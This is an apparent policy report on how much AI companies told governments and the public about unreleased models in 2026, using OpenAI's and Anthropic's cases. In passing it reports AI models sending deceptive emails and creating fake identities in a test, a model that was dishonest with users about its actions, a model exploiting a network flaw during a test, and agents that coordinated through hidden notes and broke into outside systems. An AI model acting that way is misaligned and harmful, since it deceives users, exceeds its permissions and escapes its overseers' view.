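# Will AI company executives say what their next systems can do? Incentives, framing and lessons from other industries

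## What outsiders are asking for when they ask what is coming

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Besides the models it sells, such a company usually has internal models that only its staff can use, one or two models still in training, and plans for later ones. An upcoming capability is something that one of these unreleased models can do, or that the company expects it to do, and that outsiders cannot yet observe.

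Officials, researchers and investors want to know what AI companies' next systems will be able to do. Most of the people who can tell them work at those companies, so they ask the executives. An executive could answer "What is coming?" with a test score, a hunch about next year or the size of a data centre, and those answers deserve very different amounts of trust.

### From plan to release

A company plans a new model by deciding how much computing power to use, what data to train it on and which research ideas to try. At this point, nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Staff have only expectations, based on how earlier models improved as computing power increased.

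The next stage is training, in which computers adjust the model's internal numbers, often for weeks or months, until it predicts text and completes tasks better. During training, engineers can run the unfinished model on benchmarks (standard sets of problems with known answers) and compare its results with the previous model's. After training they test it more thoroughly, including for dangerous abilities such as helping with hacking or biological weapons. Staff also begin to use the model in their own work and learn things that benchmarks rarely measure, such as whether it can work for a day without losing track of its task. Outsiders start learning what the model can do when the company releases it, if it does.

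In practice these stages overlap, and training, testing and serious use of one internal OpenAI model all happened within about a week. OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August 2026, according to N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?*, and its benchmark results were already unprecedented. On 1 September staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that carry $1 million each, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's timetable, which shows that the model's agents had an answer to one of them on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

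A company's knowledge of what its models can do may also lag behind the models themselves. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI began testing models on large numbers of unsolved problems after scores on its existing mathematics benchmarks had reached their ceiling. Before those tests, an honest executive could have said little more than that the model was better at mathematics than the company could measure.

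### The gap between internal and public models in 2026

The gap between AI companies' internal and public models is unusually easy to see in mathematics, because a proof has a date and other people can check it. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran a pilot test of AI on research problems, and Scientific American described the companies' internal efforts as "vastly outperforming their public models".

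Events during the rest of the year supported this. At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions or major progress on ten long-standing problems, all from an internal version of a model called Astra. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that the public got access to Astra in early September. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a stronger model's proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI was therefore announcing what Astra's successor could do in about the same week that outsiders first got to try Astra. A month later, OpenAI shared hundreds more manuscripts. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributed them to an internal frontier model that the company was "working to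 responsibly release", but gave no release date.

Anthropic's record is similar. In August, an unreleased research version of its model Claude produced a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the hypothesis itself. He had worked with an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

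The gap between unreleased and public models is sometimes smaller than it looks. In May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and a skilled mathematician then got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* emphasizes this and asks how much prompting or special tuning lay behind the original. The question is fair, though a counterexample is easier to find once people know one exists. But the computing behind the ten August results would have cost about $2,000 at the public price of one of OpenAI's other models, so it seems unlikely that outsiders could have closed that gap by spending more.

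### Four kinds of information

The most solid claim an executive can make is a measured result from a model that already exists. The Riemann proof is the extreme case, because outsiders could check it without taking Anthropic's word for anything. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step, and no human has read it all. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Lean cannot check whether the theorem at the top of the file is actually the Riemann hypothesis, so checkers also used two independent tools to compare it with the standard statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that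 he had verified the work on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications.

Few capabilities come with a certificate like that. If a company reports a score on a hacking test, an outsider with access can run the test again, but anyone else has to rely on the company's account. Publication also allows errors to be found. OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts within a day over a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

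A model's failure at a task is much weaker evidence of what it can do than a success. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an example from August. An employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and it tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. He told it to try again, mostly with messages like "keep going", and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. This second attempt raised the proportion of the relevant points that mathematicians can prove lie where Riemann said they do from 41.6% to 67.2%. If someone had asked an executive between the two attempts whether Claude could make progress in this area, the executive could have accurately answered that it had tried and failed, but that answer would have led outsiders to underestimate the model.

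The next kind is early signs from a model in training, which are real measurements of an unfinished model. OpenAI's staff saw such signs in the last days of August and were right to take them seriously, but another model's results might look promising early on and then level off. Only people with access can see these measurements, and they quickly go out of date.

Plans for computing power and research are different because the company controls them. An executive can speak about them with authority but still turn out wrong, because companies change their plans and often have not settled them. Just before the August announcement, The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* relayed a report that OpenAI had no release date and had not decided whether Astra would be GPT-6 or a variant of GPT-5. "We haven't decided" would have been a truthful answer at that point. About five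 weeks later, the model was on sale as GPT-6 Astra.

Forecasts are the least reliable kind of answer outsiders can get. When Anthropic published the August result, it said it did not expect the techniques involved to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* told readers that the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. The proof arrived three months later. Anthropic's statement may well still be correct, because it concerned the techniques, and Alpöge built on a different line of work. But a reader who took it as a forecast about Claude would have been badly wrong, even though nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, was luckier with his wording. He wrote of Astra at the start of August, "Sadly, no Millennium Prize Problems (yet)",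 and one followed about five weeks later. Forecasts can also be too optimistic. Outsiders can't infer much about a forecaster's honesty from a miss in either direction, or about a forecast's accuracy from the forecaster's sincerity.

### What counts as candour

An executive's answer counts as candid here if it is true, leaves out nothing the asker would think important, and comes early enough to act on.

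Suppose that in February a company tested an internal model, and it broke into a practice computer network without human help in six out of ten attempts. In March a legislator asks the chief executive whether the company's AI can do such things. "No" would be false. "Nothing we offer to the public can do that" would be true, but it would leave the legislator believing that the company has no AI with this ability. "Our newest internal model managed it six times in ten last month, and we hope to release it in June" passes all three tests. If the executive held the same facts back until the morning of the release, they would still be true and complete, but the legislator could do very little with them.

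A company can answer candidly without knowing what its next system will be able to do. If it has only just begun training, it might reply, "We can't tell yet. We will test for it in May and write to you by the end of that month." That answer is candid if the company has no early signs to report.

The second test causes most of the difficulty, because it depends on what the asker cares about. Alpöge's announcement is a useful example, though he is an employee rather than an executive. The announcement was true, but International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out that it did not say which version of Claude he had used. That omission would hardly matter to a number theorist, but the version was the most important detail for an official trying to track the gap between internal and public models.

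Alpöge finished the claimed proof late on a Sunday and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it. He went public that Friday, a day after the company's shares began trading, as Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reported. He wrote that "there was a constraint to respect" and that a cynical reading of the timing is false, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He did not explain the constraint. A five-day delay makes no difference to a mathematical result, but it might make a good deal of difference if the news were that a model could break into hospital networks.

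Publicity can look like candour. In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems from a well-known list. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions in the literature that the keeper of the list had missed. Even when publicity is accurate, the company chooses the subject and the date. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* summarises an interview in which Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this point. A company well ahead of its rivals could release products only slightly better than theirs and keep its best systems secret. Cotra would like companies to publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, regardless of what they have to sell at the time.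 OpenAI's October release went some way towards this by stating that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, so readers could see that the successes were a selection.

Complying with a disclosure commitment may not tell outsiders what they want to know. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports for significant new public models, then released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's safety results. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* concedes that this may have kept the letter of the promise, but for those weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous capabilities at all. A law's wording can also fall short of what the public wanted to learn from it.

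Candour is also different from handing over a model for testing. In a pre-release review, a government body or outside evaluator tests a model before the public can use it, which yields measured results that do not depend on the company's word. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues for such outside evaluation under the motto "trust but verify". But the testers examine only the model they are given, so they will not know about the one in training, or what the company plans to build with it, unless somebody tells them.

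### Who is asking, and what they would do with the answer

Government testing bodies, which some countries call safety institutes, want time to prepare for new models. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models under agreements with developers. If CAISI learned early that a model was getting good at chemistry, it could find chemists and build a test before the model arrived. Early signs would be useful even if half of them turned out to be false alarms.

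Legislators move more slowly and need to know what to legislate about. A rough but honest account of a company's plans may serve them better than a precise score for a model that will be out of date before a bill leaves committee. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and by November had replaced it as its flagship with the model announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

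Researchers outside the companies could use an early answer to look for mistakes in a company's own safety tests and to prepare defences. Transformer argues that biosecurity experts need to know immediately if a model can explain new routes to a biological weapon. Also in Transformer, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asks companies to disclose a capability close to when they notice it, so that the public has longer to prepare. Investors would use the same information to decide what a company is worth, so an executive speaking to them has different concerns.

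These groups do not all need the same information, and people disagree about whether telling only the government would be enough. Confidential reporting is attractive because it keeps secrets from rivals, but Cotra doubts that it would work. She argues that the useful indicators are still changing, and that a small agency short of technical staff would struggle to interpret them or to raise an alarm that anyone believed. She compares this to a pandemic in which only governments had the epidemiological data. Her argument is stronger for evidence that is hard to interpret, such as how much of a company's code AI now both writes and reviews, than for a plain fact with an obvious recipient, such as a flaw in software that hospitals use.

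### Two senses of framing

How outsiders ask may affect what they hear, and "framing" covers two things. One is the wording of the question. During the Navier–Stokes affair, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on related problems with Alpöge, feared that OpenAI's model had benefited from drafts he had put into the company's coding tool. He asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. By his account, which Willison quotes, the reply was that the model "did not look up user data", which addressed access but not training. He asked again about training and got no answer. OpenAI has since said that neither its agents nor its researchers saw the work before publication, but it did not rule out that anonymised data from his use had helped to improve its models, as N+ reported.

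The other sense of framing covers everything around the words: the stated purpose of the meeting, the setting, and what will happen to the company afterwards. A senator might ask "What can your newest internal model do that your public one can't?" at a televised hearing, and an official might ask the same question, word for word, in a closed session on protecting the power grid. The executive has different things to fear in each setting. Non-confrontational engagement, which means presenting the exchange as shared problem-solving rather than a search for fault, is mainly framing in this second sense. The questions can still be worded very exactly, and a friendly meeting full of vague questions could easily produce less information than a stiff one with precise questions. Evidence about one sense does not carry over to the other. An experiment on how people respond to differently worded questions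 is weak evidence about whether a chief executive will talk more freely after a promise that nobody will use the answer against the company.

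## What executives have disclosed before release, and to whom

In the two best-documented cases of 2026, OpenAI showed the US government what its next model could do weeks before the public could use it. OpenAI told the public less, although it once published a warning the day after reaching the conclusion the warning was based on. When OpenAI's models got into an Australian government website, the government didn't learn of it for about three months.

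Almost all of this evidence concerns models that already existed. There is much less evidence of executives telling anyone what they planned to build next. They may well do so in private, but those conversations leave little record, whereas an agreement to test models usually comes with a press release.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had signed by the following July. In the two commitments that dealt directly with disclosure, the companies said they would share information about dangerous or emergent capabilities with governments and other companies, and would report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The public reports were only for new models that the companies released, so a company could keep the reporting commitment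 without mentioning a model in training.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looks for evidence that each of the 16 companies did what it promised. It counts only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

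These scores measure public evidence, which may be quite different from companies' behaviour. A company that briefed officials every month but published nothing about it would have scored zero for sharing information with government. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and attribute it to the White House collecting promises without setting up any way to monitor them. They suggest that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they did to meet it.

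The original wording also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders had no obligations for its newest model. The September 2023 version mostly fixed this by comparing a new model with the same company's previous best.

Companies made their next round of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, after which twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A framework doesn't describe a particular model, but it can help outsiders understand later announcements. If it defines a level of danger and the steps that follow, outsiders who learn that a new model has reached that level have some idea of how dangerous the company considers it and what the company is supposed to do next.

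Most of the frameworks are too vague to help much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because nuclear power had decades to develop its practices, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. This suggests that the companies could have done much better without inventing anything. Many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. The ratings cover only what the companies wrote, and a company might do better or worse in practice.

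Companies can also rewrite these documents. Anthropic had pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra* reports that Anthropic scaled back this pledge in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe if its rivals carried on. In July the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the institute gave none of the companies it graded more than a C+. The institute is a critic of the industry, so its grades are best read alongside the changes the companies made.

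Promises to let governments test models were also slow to take effect. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in late 2023 partly to do such testing, but Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer that had given it anything close to pre-release access.

### What the US government gets to test

Access had improved a great deal by 2026, at least in the United States. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, adding to earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

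These evaluations do well on the first test of candour because officials can measure a model's abilities themselves. It is harder to judge whether they happen early enough, because the announcement gives a single total for evaluations before and after release and omits how long before release the early ones took place.

Testing can also reveal behaviour that no executive would have thought to mention. In July 2026 the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and some safeguards switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Nolan (2026) adds in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that researchers still do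 not fully understand why the models turned from the test environment to real targets.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a broader voluntary system. It invites developers to discuss with the government whether a model under development is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and then to give officials access for up to 30 days before release. The law firm WilmerHale's client guide, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, stresses that the order creates no licence, compulsory testing or government veto. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, a draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14.

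The order left the details to a framework, which the White House presented to the leading companies on 4 August and decided not to publish. According to reports collected by Nolan, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, although one person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Models whose weights anyone can download appear to be excluded.

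Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). This makes sense for testing, because results from an unfinished model may not apply to the product. But it means officials first examine a model near the end of its development, when the company's staff may have been using it for weeks. The framework therefore gives little early warning, unless executives volunteer information in conversation.

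Developers may also have a good reason to submit a model as late as possible. The framework reportedly places the model in a high-security environment during the review and limits the company's own employees' access to it. If that is right, a developer that submitted its best model for a month could make less use of it in its own research.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the White House had been able to preview the model's abilities. The source also said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before a dispute over Anthropic's models earlier in June. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small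 group of government-approved partners.

OpenAI agreed, and its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced the limited launch on 26 June. It confirmed that OpenAI had shown the government both its plans and the model's capabilities. This is one of the few cases where a company has openly described sharing both. However, the plans were for launching a finished model, and OpenAI did not mention sharing anything about later models.

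CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The model became generally available on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration, but a White House official objected that companies need no permission and that the timing of releases is entirely up to them.

Judged by the three tests, the private briefing was clearly early enough, because officials acted on it, but nobody outside can tell how complete it was. The public got its information 13 days before general release, and some of it was quite specific. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. That detail is useful to people who defend computer networks because it covers both what the model did and where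 it stopped.

OpenAI wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, and Altman complained publicly about "the government picking the customers", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reported, though he did not object to extensive safety testing. The company had shown officials a powerful model and then had to postpone most of its sales. Any executive would probably consider that when deciding what to show officials next time.

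### Astra

Around the end of July, Altman talked mainly about the capabilities of Astra, OpenAI's next model, in meetings with the White House and the rest of the administration, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. The public could not use Astra until 3 September, so officials had about five weeks' notice.

The public got its first warning about the model's hacking abilities soon after those meetings. On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had promised more testing before any release, slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security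 requirements. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This had previously been described only as a possibility. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release two days later.

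This is probably the best example of public candour in the record. OpenAI named a specific danger, was open about its uncertainty, and gave 27 days' notice. Outsiders did not know which flaws Astra would find, but a hospital or bank could still use the time to install overdue updates and find extra staff. The Seoul-era promises also helped, because OpenAI's framework already defined the critical level and required stronger safeguards at that level. Readers could therefore learn more from the warning than that the new model was very good at hacking.

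There are also less generous explanations. Announcing that a model may be dangerously capable also advertises it, and OpenAI would have had to explain the delay somehow. But outsiders could use the information whatever the company's motives were.

OpenAI was much vaguer about what would come after Astra. Shortly before the release, at a meeting of technology ministers in North Carolina, Altman told a reporter that the administration had reviewed Astra. He said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it." He then asked people to take OpenAI's word that it had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", and to think about the effects on society. Axios published the interview in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*.

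The remark was true, because the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was already in training. But a minister who read the interview would not have learned what the new models could do, when they might arrive or what evidence Altman had. The remark therefore gave officials very little to act on and did badly on the second test. The new model had been in training for only a few days, so Altman may not have known much more himself. He could still have said that early benchmark results were unusually strong and that OpenAI would know more in a fortnight.

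### What else the public has heard

OpenAI has published more about the direction of its research than about any particular future model. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a rare public plan with a date. A November follow-up reported that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

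A few days later, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Researchers can extend the trend to estimate how well the next models will predict text before they are trained, but they can't easily tell from this whether those models will be able to design a virus or run a company's accounts. OpenAI also forecast that AI could conceivably bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

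Both publications come close to the regular reporting that Cotra has asked for, though OpenAI still chose what to measure and when to publish. The research figures may also depend on which tasks staff give to agents. The rise from 23% to 46% understates progress if researchers assign harder work as the agents improve, but overstates it if researchers learn to avoid assigning tasks that agents fail at.

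In late September OpenAI announced that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the BBC that the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and sometimes acted without their permission. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had suspended training of its most powerful models, after a different model exploited a flaw in network settings to get answers from an outside chatbot during a test. Companies rarely describe the faults of products they have decided not to sell. OpenAI may have benefited from showing restraint, since Florida was asking a court at the time to stop it from developing new models without further safeguards. Even so, safety researchers learned about faults they would otherwise have had to guess at.

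Anthropic let selected organisations use a preview of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, before releasing a more heavily safeguarded version in June. This lets the public know that an ability exists before everyone can use it. That same month, Mint notes, the company published a warning about models that can improve themselves and called for an industry-wide pause.

Outsiders have also learned about internal models because something went wrong. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, two OpenAI researchers told a security conference that the events leading to the break-in began in early May, when agents testing an unreleased model struggled with their tasks and started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partly finished attacks and divided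 up work. Officials would want to know that an upcoming system could organise in this way, and they might not have heard of it without the break-in. OpenAI may not have understood what was happening in May either, in which case even a candid executive could not have warned them.

### Late and missing documents

A company can show officials a model early and still tell the public very little about it on release. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI published no system card (a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests) for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4. British lawmakers scrutinized Google's long delay in publishing documents for Gemini 2.5.

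*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published last December, scores 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their flagship models, including training data, risks and environmental impact. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the index changed its criteria and added four companies that all landed in the bottom half, so part of the fall in the average comes from these changes. Among the six companies included in every edition, OpenAI dropped from second place to fifth.

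These scores are only indirect evidence about unreleased models. IBM can describe its training data in great detail without disclosing what it will build next year, and OpenAI, which ranked poorly, later published the Astra warning. The index is more useful as evidence about companies' habits. Scores range from 14 to 95, which suggests that companies have a lot of choice over how much they publish and that competition alone does not force them to be secretive.

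### The delay in telling Australia

OpenAI's models accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and testing. One incident, a breach of a Medicare data portal, happened in June 2026, the month OpenAI was showing GPT-5.6 to the White House. Australia's government heard about it in September, through an email to a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public later that month.

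The email failed the third test of candour, even if every word of it was accurate. For about three months, officials could not check what else the models had reached or warn other agencies. Some of the delay may have come from OpenAI detecting the breach late rather than reporting it late. The company apologised and conceded that it should have responded better. The Korea Times reported that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, would appear before a government committee in early October.

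The contrast with Washington may simply reflect OpenAI's existing contacts there. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government, and OpenAI's staff had spent weeks dealing with its testers. OpenAI's email to a public mailbox in Australia suggests that it either had no such contact there or didn't use it. The US government also had far more power over OpenAI's launches, and it is hard to tell from one case whether the contacts or the power mattered more.

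### Will voluntary sharing last?

In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers. The paper argued that voluntary information sharing already faced hurdles and would probably become insufficient as companies had more to lose from transparency. It recommended that the government prepare a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case the voluntary system failed, and that Congress strengthen protection for whistleblowers.

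They were right that sharing has drawbacks for companies. OpenAI had to delay most of its GPT-5.6 launch after showing the model to officials, and the August framework may limit a company's use of its own model during a review. But the predicted decline in sharing has not happened so far, at least for access to models. CAISI signed more agreements, the leading companies accepted the framework, and OpenAI submitted Astra despite its complaints about GPT-5.6.

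This doesn't prove that voluntary sharing works. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models, which in effect forced the company to withdraw them from the market. An executive who watched this might reasonably have decided that refusing a "voluntary" review was riskier than agreeing to one. Egan and colleagues' prediction could still come true if the government relaxed its pressure, or if companies kept handing over finished models but said less about those in training. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing the second change, except through the limited reporting that laws such as California's SB 53 require, because they already know so little about what executives say in private.

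The table lists the main cases, most of which involve OpenAI because it has the fullest public record for 2026.

| Who learned | What they learned | How early | In what detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | What models could do, in more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Before release in some cases; no public figures on how long before | Direct testing, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| US officials | GPT-5.6's capabilities and OpenAI's launch plans | Before the limited launch of 26 June and about two weeks or more before general release | A preview, then CAISI testing; the briefings remain private |
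| The public | GPT-5.6's capabilities | 13 days before general release | Benchmark scores and some limits on its hacking ability |
| US officials | Astra's capabilities, then the planned delay | About five weeks before release | Meetings with Altman, then a government review |
| The public | Astra's possible critical cyber capability | 27 days before release, and a day after OpenAI reached that view | A danger level that OpenAI had already defined |
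| The public | That models well beyond Astra were coming | About a week before the first published result | No abilities, dates or figures |
| The public | How much research OpenAI's agents could do | Within about three weeks of the end of the month measured | Success rates by type of task, and a target for March 2028 |
| The public | Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | When OpenAI announced the cancellation | A general description of its faults |
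| The public | Safety results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Weeks after release | A model card and technical report |
| Australia's government | The breach of a Medicare data portal | About three months after it happened | An email to a public mailbox |

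## Work out what the executive gains and loses by telling

OpenAI had to postpone most of its GPT-5.6 sales after it showed the model to officials, whereas a company that shows investors a powerful model may raise more money. Economists have studied choices like this since the early 1980s, and their models suggest that how to encourage disclosure depends on whether outsiders can check the information. For facts they can check, it helps to reduce what the company loses to rivals by speaking, while leniency alone leads to more silence. For plans and forecasts, which outsiders mostly can't check, leniency can help, but only if it makes companies with dangerous models want officials to know about them.

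The models describe idealised firms, and AI companies break several of their assumptions.

### What each audience can do to the company

Economists use the term "disclosure cost" for what a company loses by revealing a fact, apart from what the audience then thinks of the company. Rivals are the main source of this cost, because they might copy a method, or learn that something is possible and put more people on it. Bommasani and colleagues also list security among the drawbacks of transparency, but they note that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use. Preparing an answer should therefore take little extra work, and most of the disclosure cost comes from who else might read it.

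AI companies seem more likely to speed up than to be discouraged when they learn that a rival is ahead. If the news did discourage them, the leader would have a reason to publish it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' willingness to choose unsafe development depended on their position in the race and on what had happened earlier in the game. Their general appetite for risk predicted little once the analysis included those factors. Players in a game have no boards or safety teams, and these analyses were exploratory. Still, the result gives an executive who worries about safety a reason other than profit to hide a lead, since rivals who learn they are behind may develop their systems less safely.

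Telling rivals could also slow a race if every company did it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies whose internal systems are ahead of their public ones, and finds that they can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, because this helps them keep to an agreed pace. An executive acting alone can expect less, because *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds in its model that when one company slows to the pace that would suit them all, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace.

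Regulators can delay a launch or restrict sales, but they can also offer companies benefits. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reported that in March 2025 OpenAI proposed protection from state AI laws for companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government on security risks. OpenAI also suggested an easier route to government contracts. Its leaders evidently thought they could trade information for benefits like these.

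Investors reward companies whose technology looks promising. Milgrom (2008), *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, begins with a company selling shares to the public, whose officers present audited accounts, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of new technology. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced preliminary filings for share listings in early June 2026, so their executives had an unusually strong reason to impress investors that summer, within the limits of securities law. Promising systems probably attract recruits too, since ambitious researchers want to work on the best models. But staff also care about danger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. An executive who hides a danger from outsiders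 may have to explain that decision to employees like these.

The public may respond to a warning with alarm or with trust, and an executive can't easily predict which. A company that warns of a danger and turns out to be right may get credit later, but it has to deal with the bad press first.

Executives may also be genuinely worried. Altman told reporters that the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Such worry could lead an executive to brief officials early but publish little, for fear of helping attackers or speeding up rivals. But outsiders can't infer candour from expressions of concern. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 role-playing games about the future of AI. Players representing technology firms generally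 stressed safety to governments and often gave it low priority internally. This finding comes from the recollections of three people who ran the games, so it is better evidence of how easily the pattern arises than of how often real executives behave this way.

### Why silence can give a company away

Suppose a company can prove what its model can do, perhaps by letting a government tester run it. The company can refuse to share this information, but it can't lie about it. Economists call this verifiable disclosure.

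Suppose a model's capability can be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Investors pay more for a more capable model, and a company loses nothing by saying how capable its model is. If only companies above 0.8 speak, investors will assume that a silent company has the average capability of the silent group, which is 0.4. Every silent company above 0.4 then gains by speaking too. The average of the remaining silent companies falls to 0.2, more of them speak, and the process continues until only the very weakest has nothing to gain by speaking.

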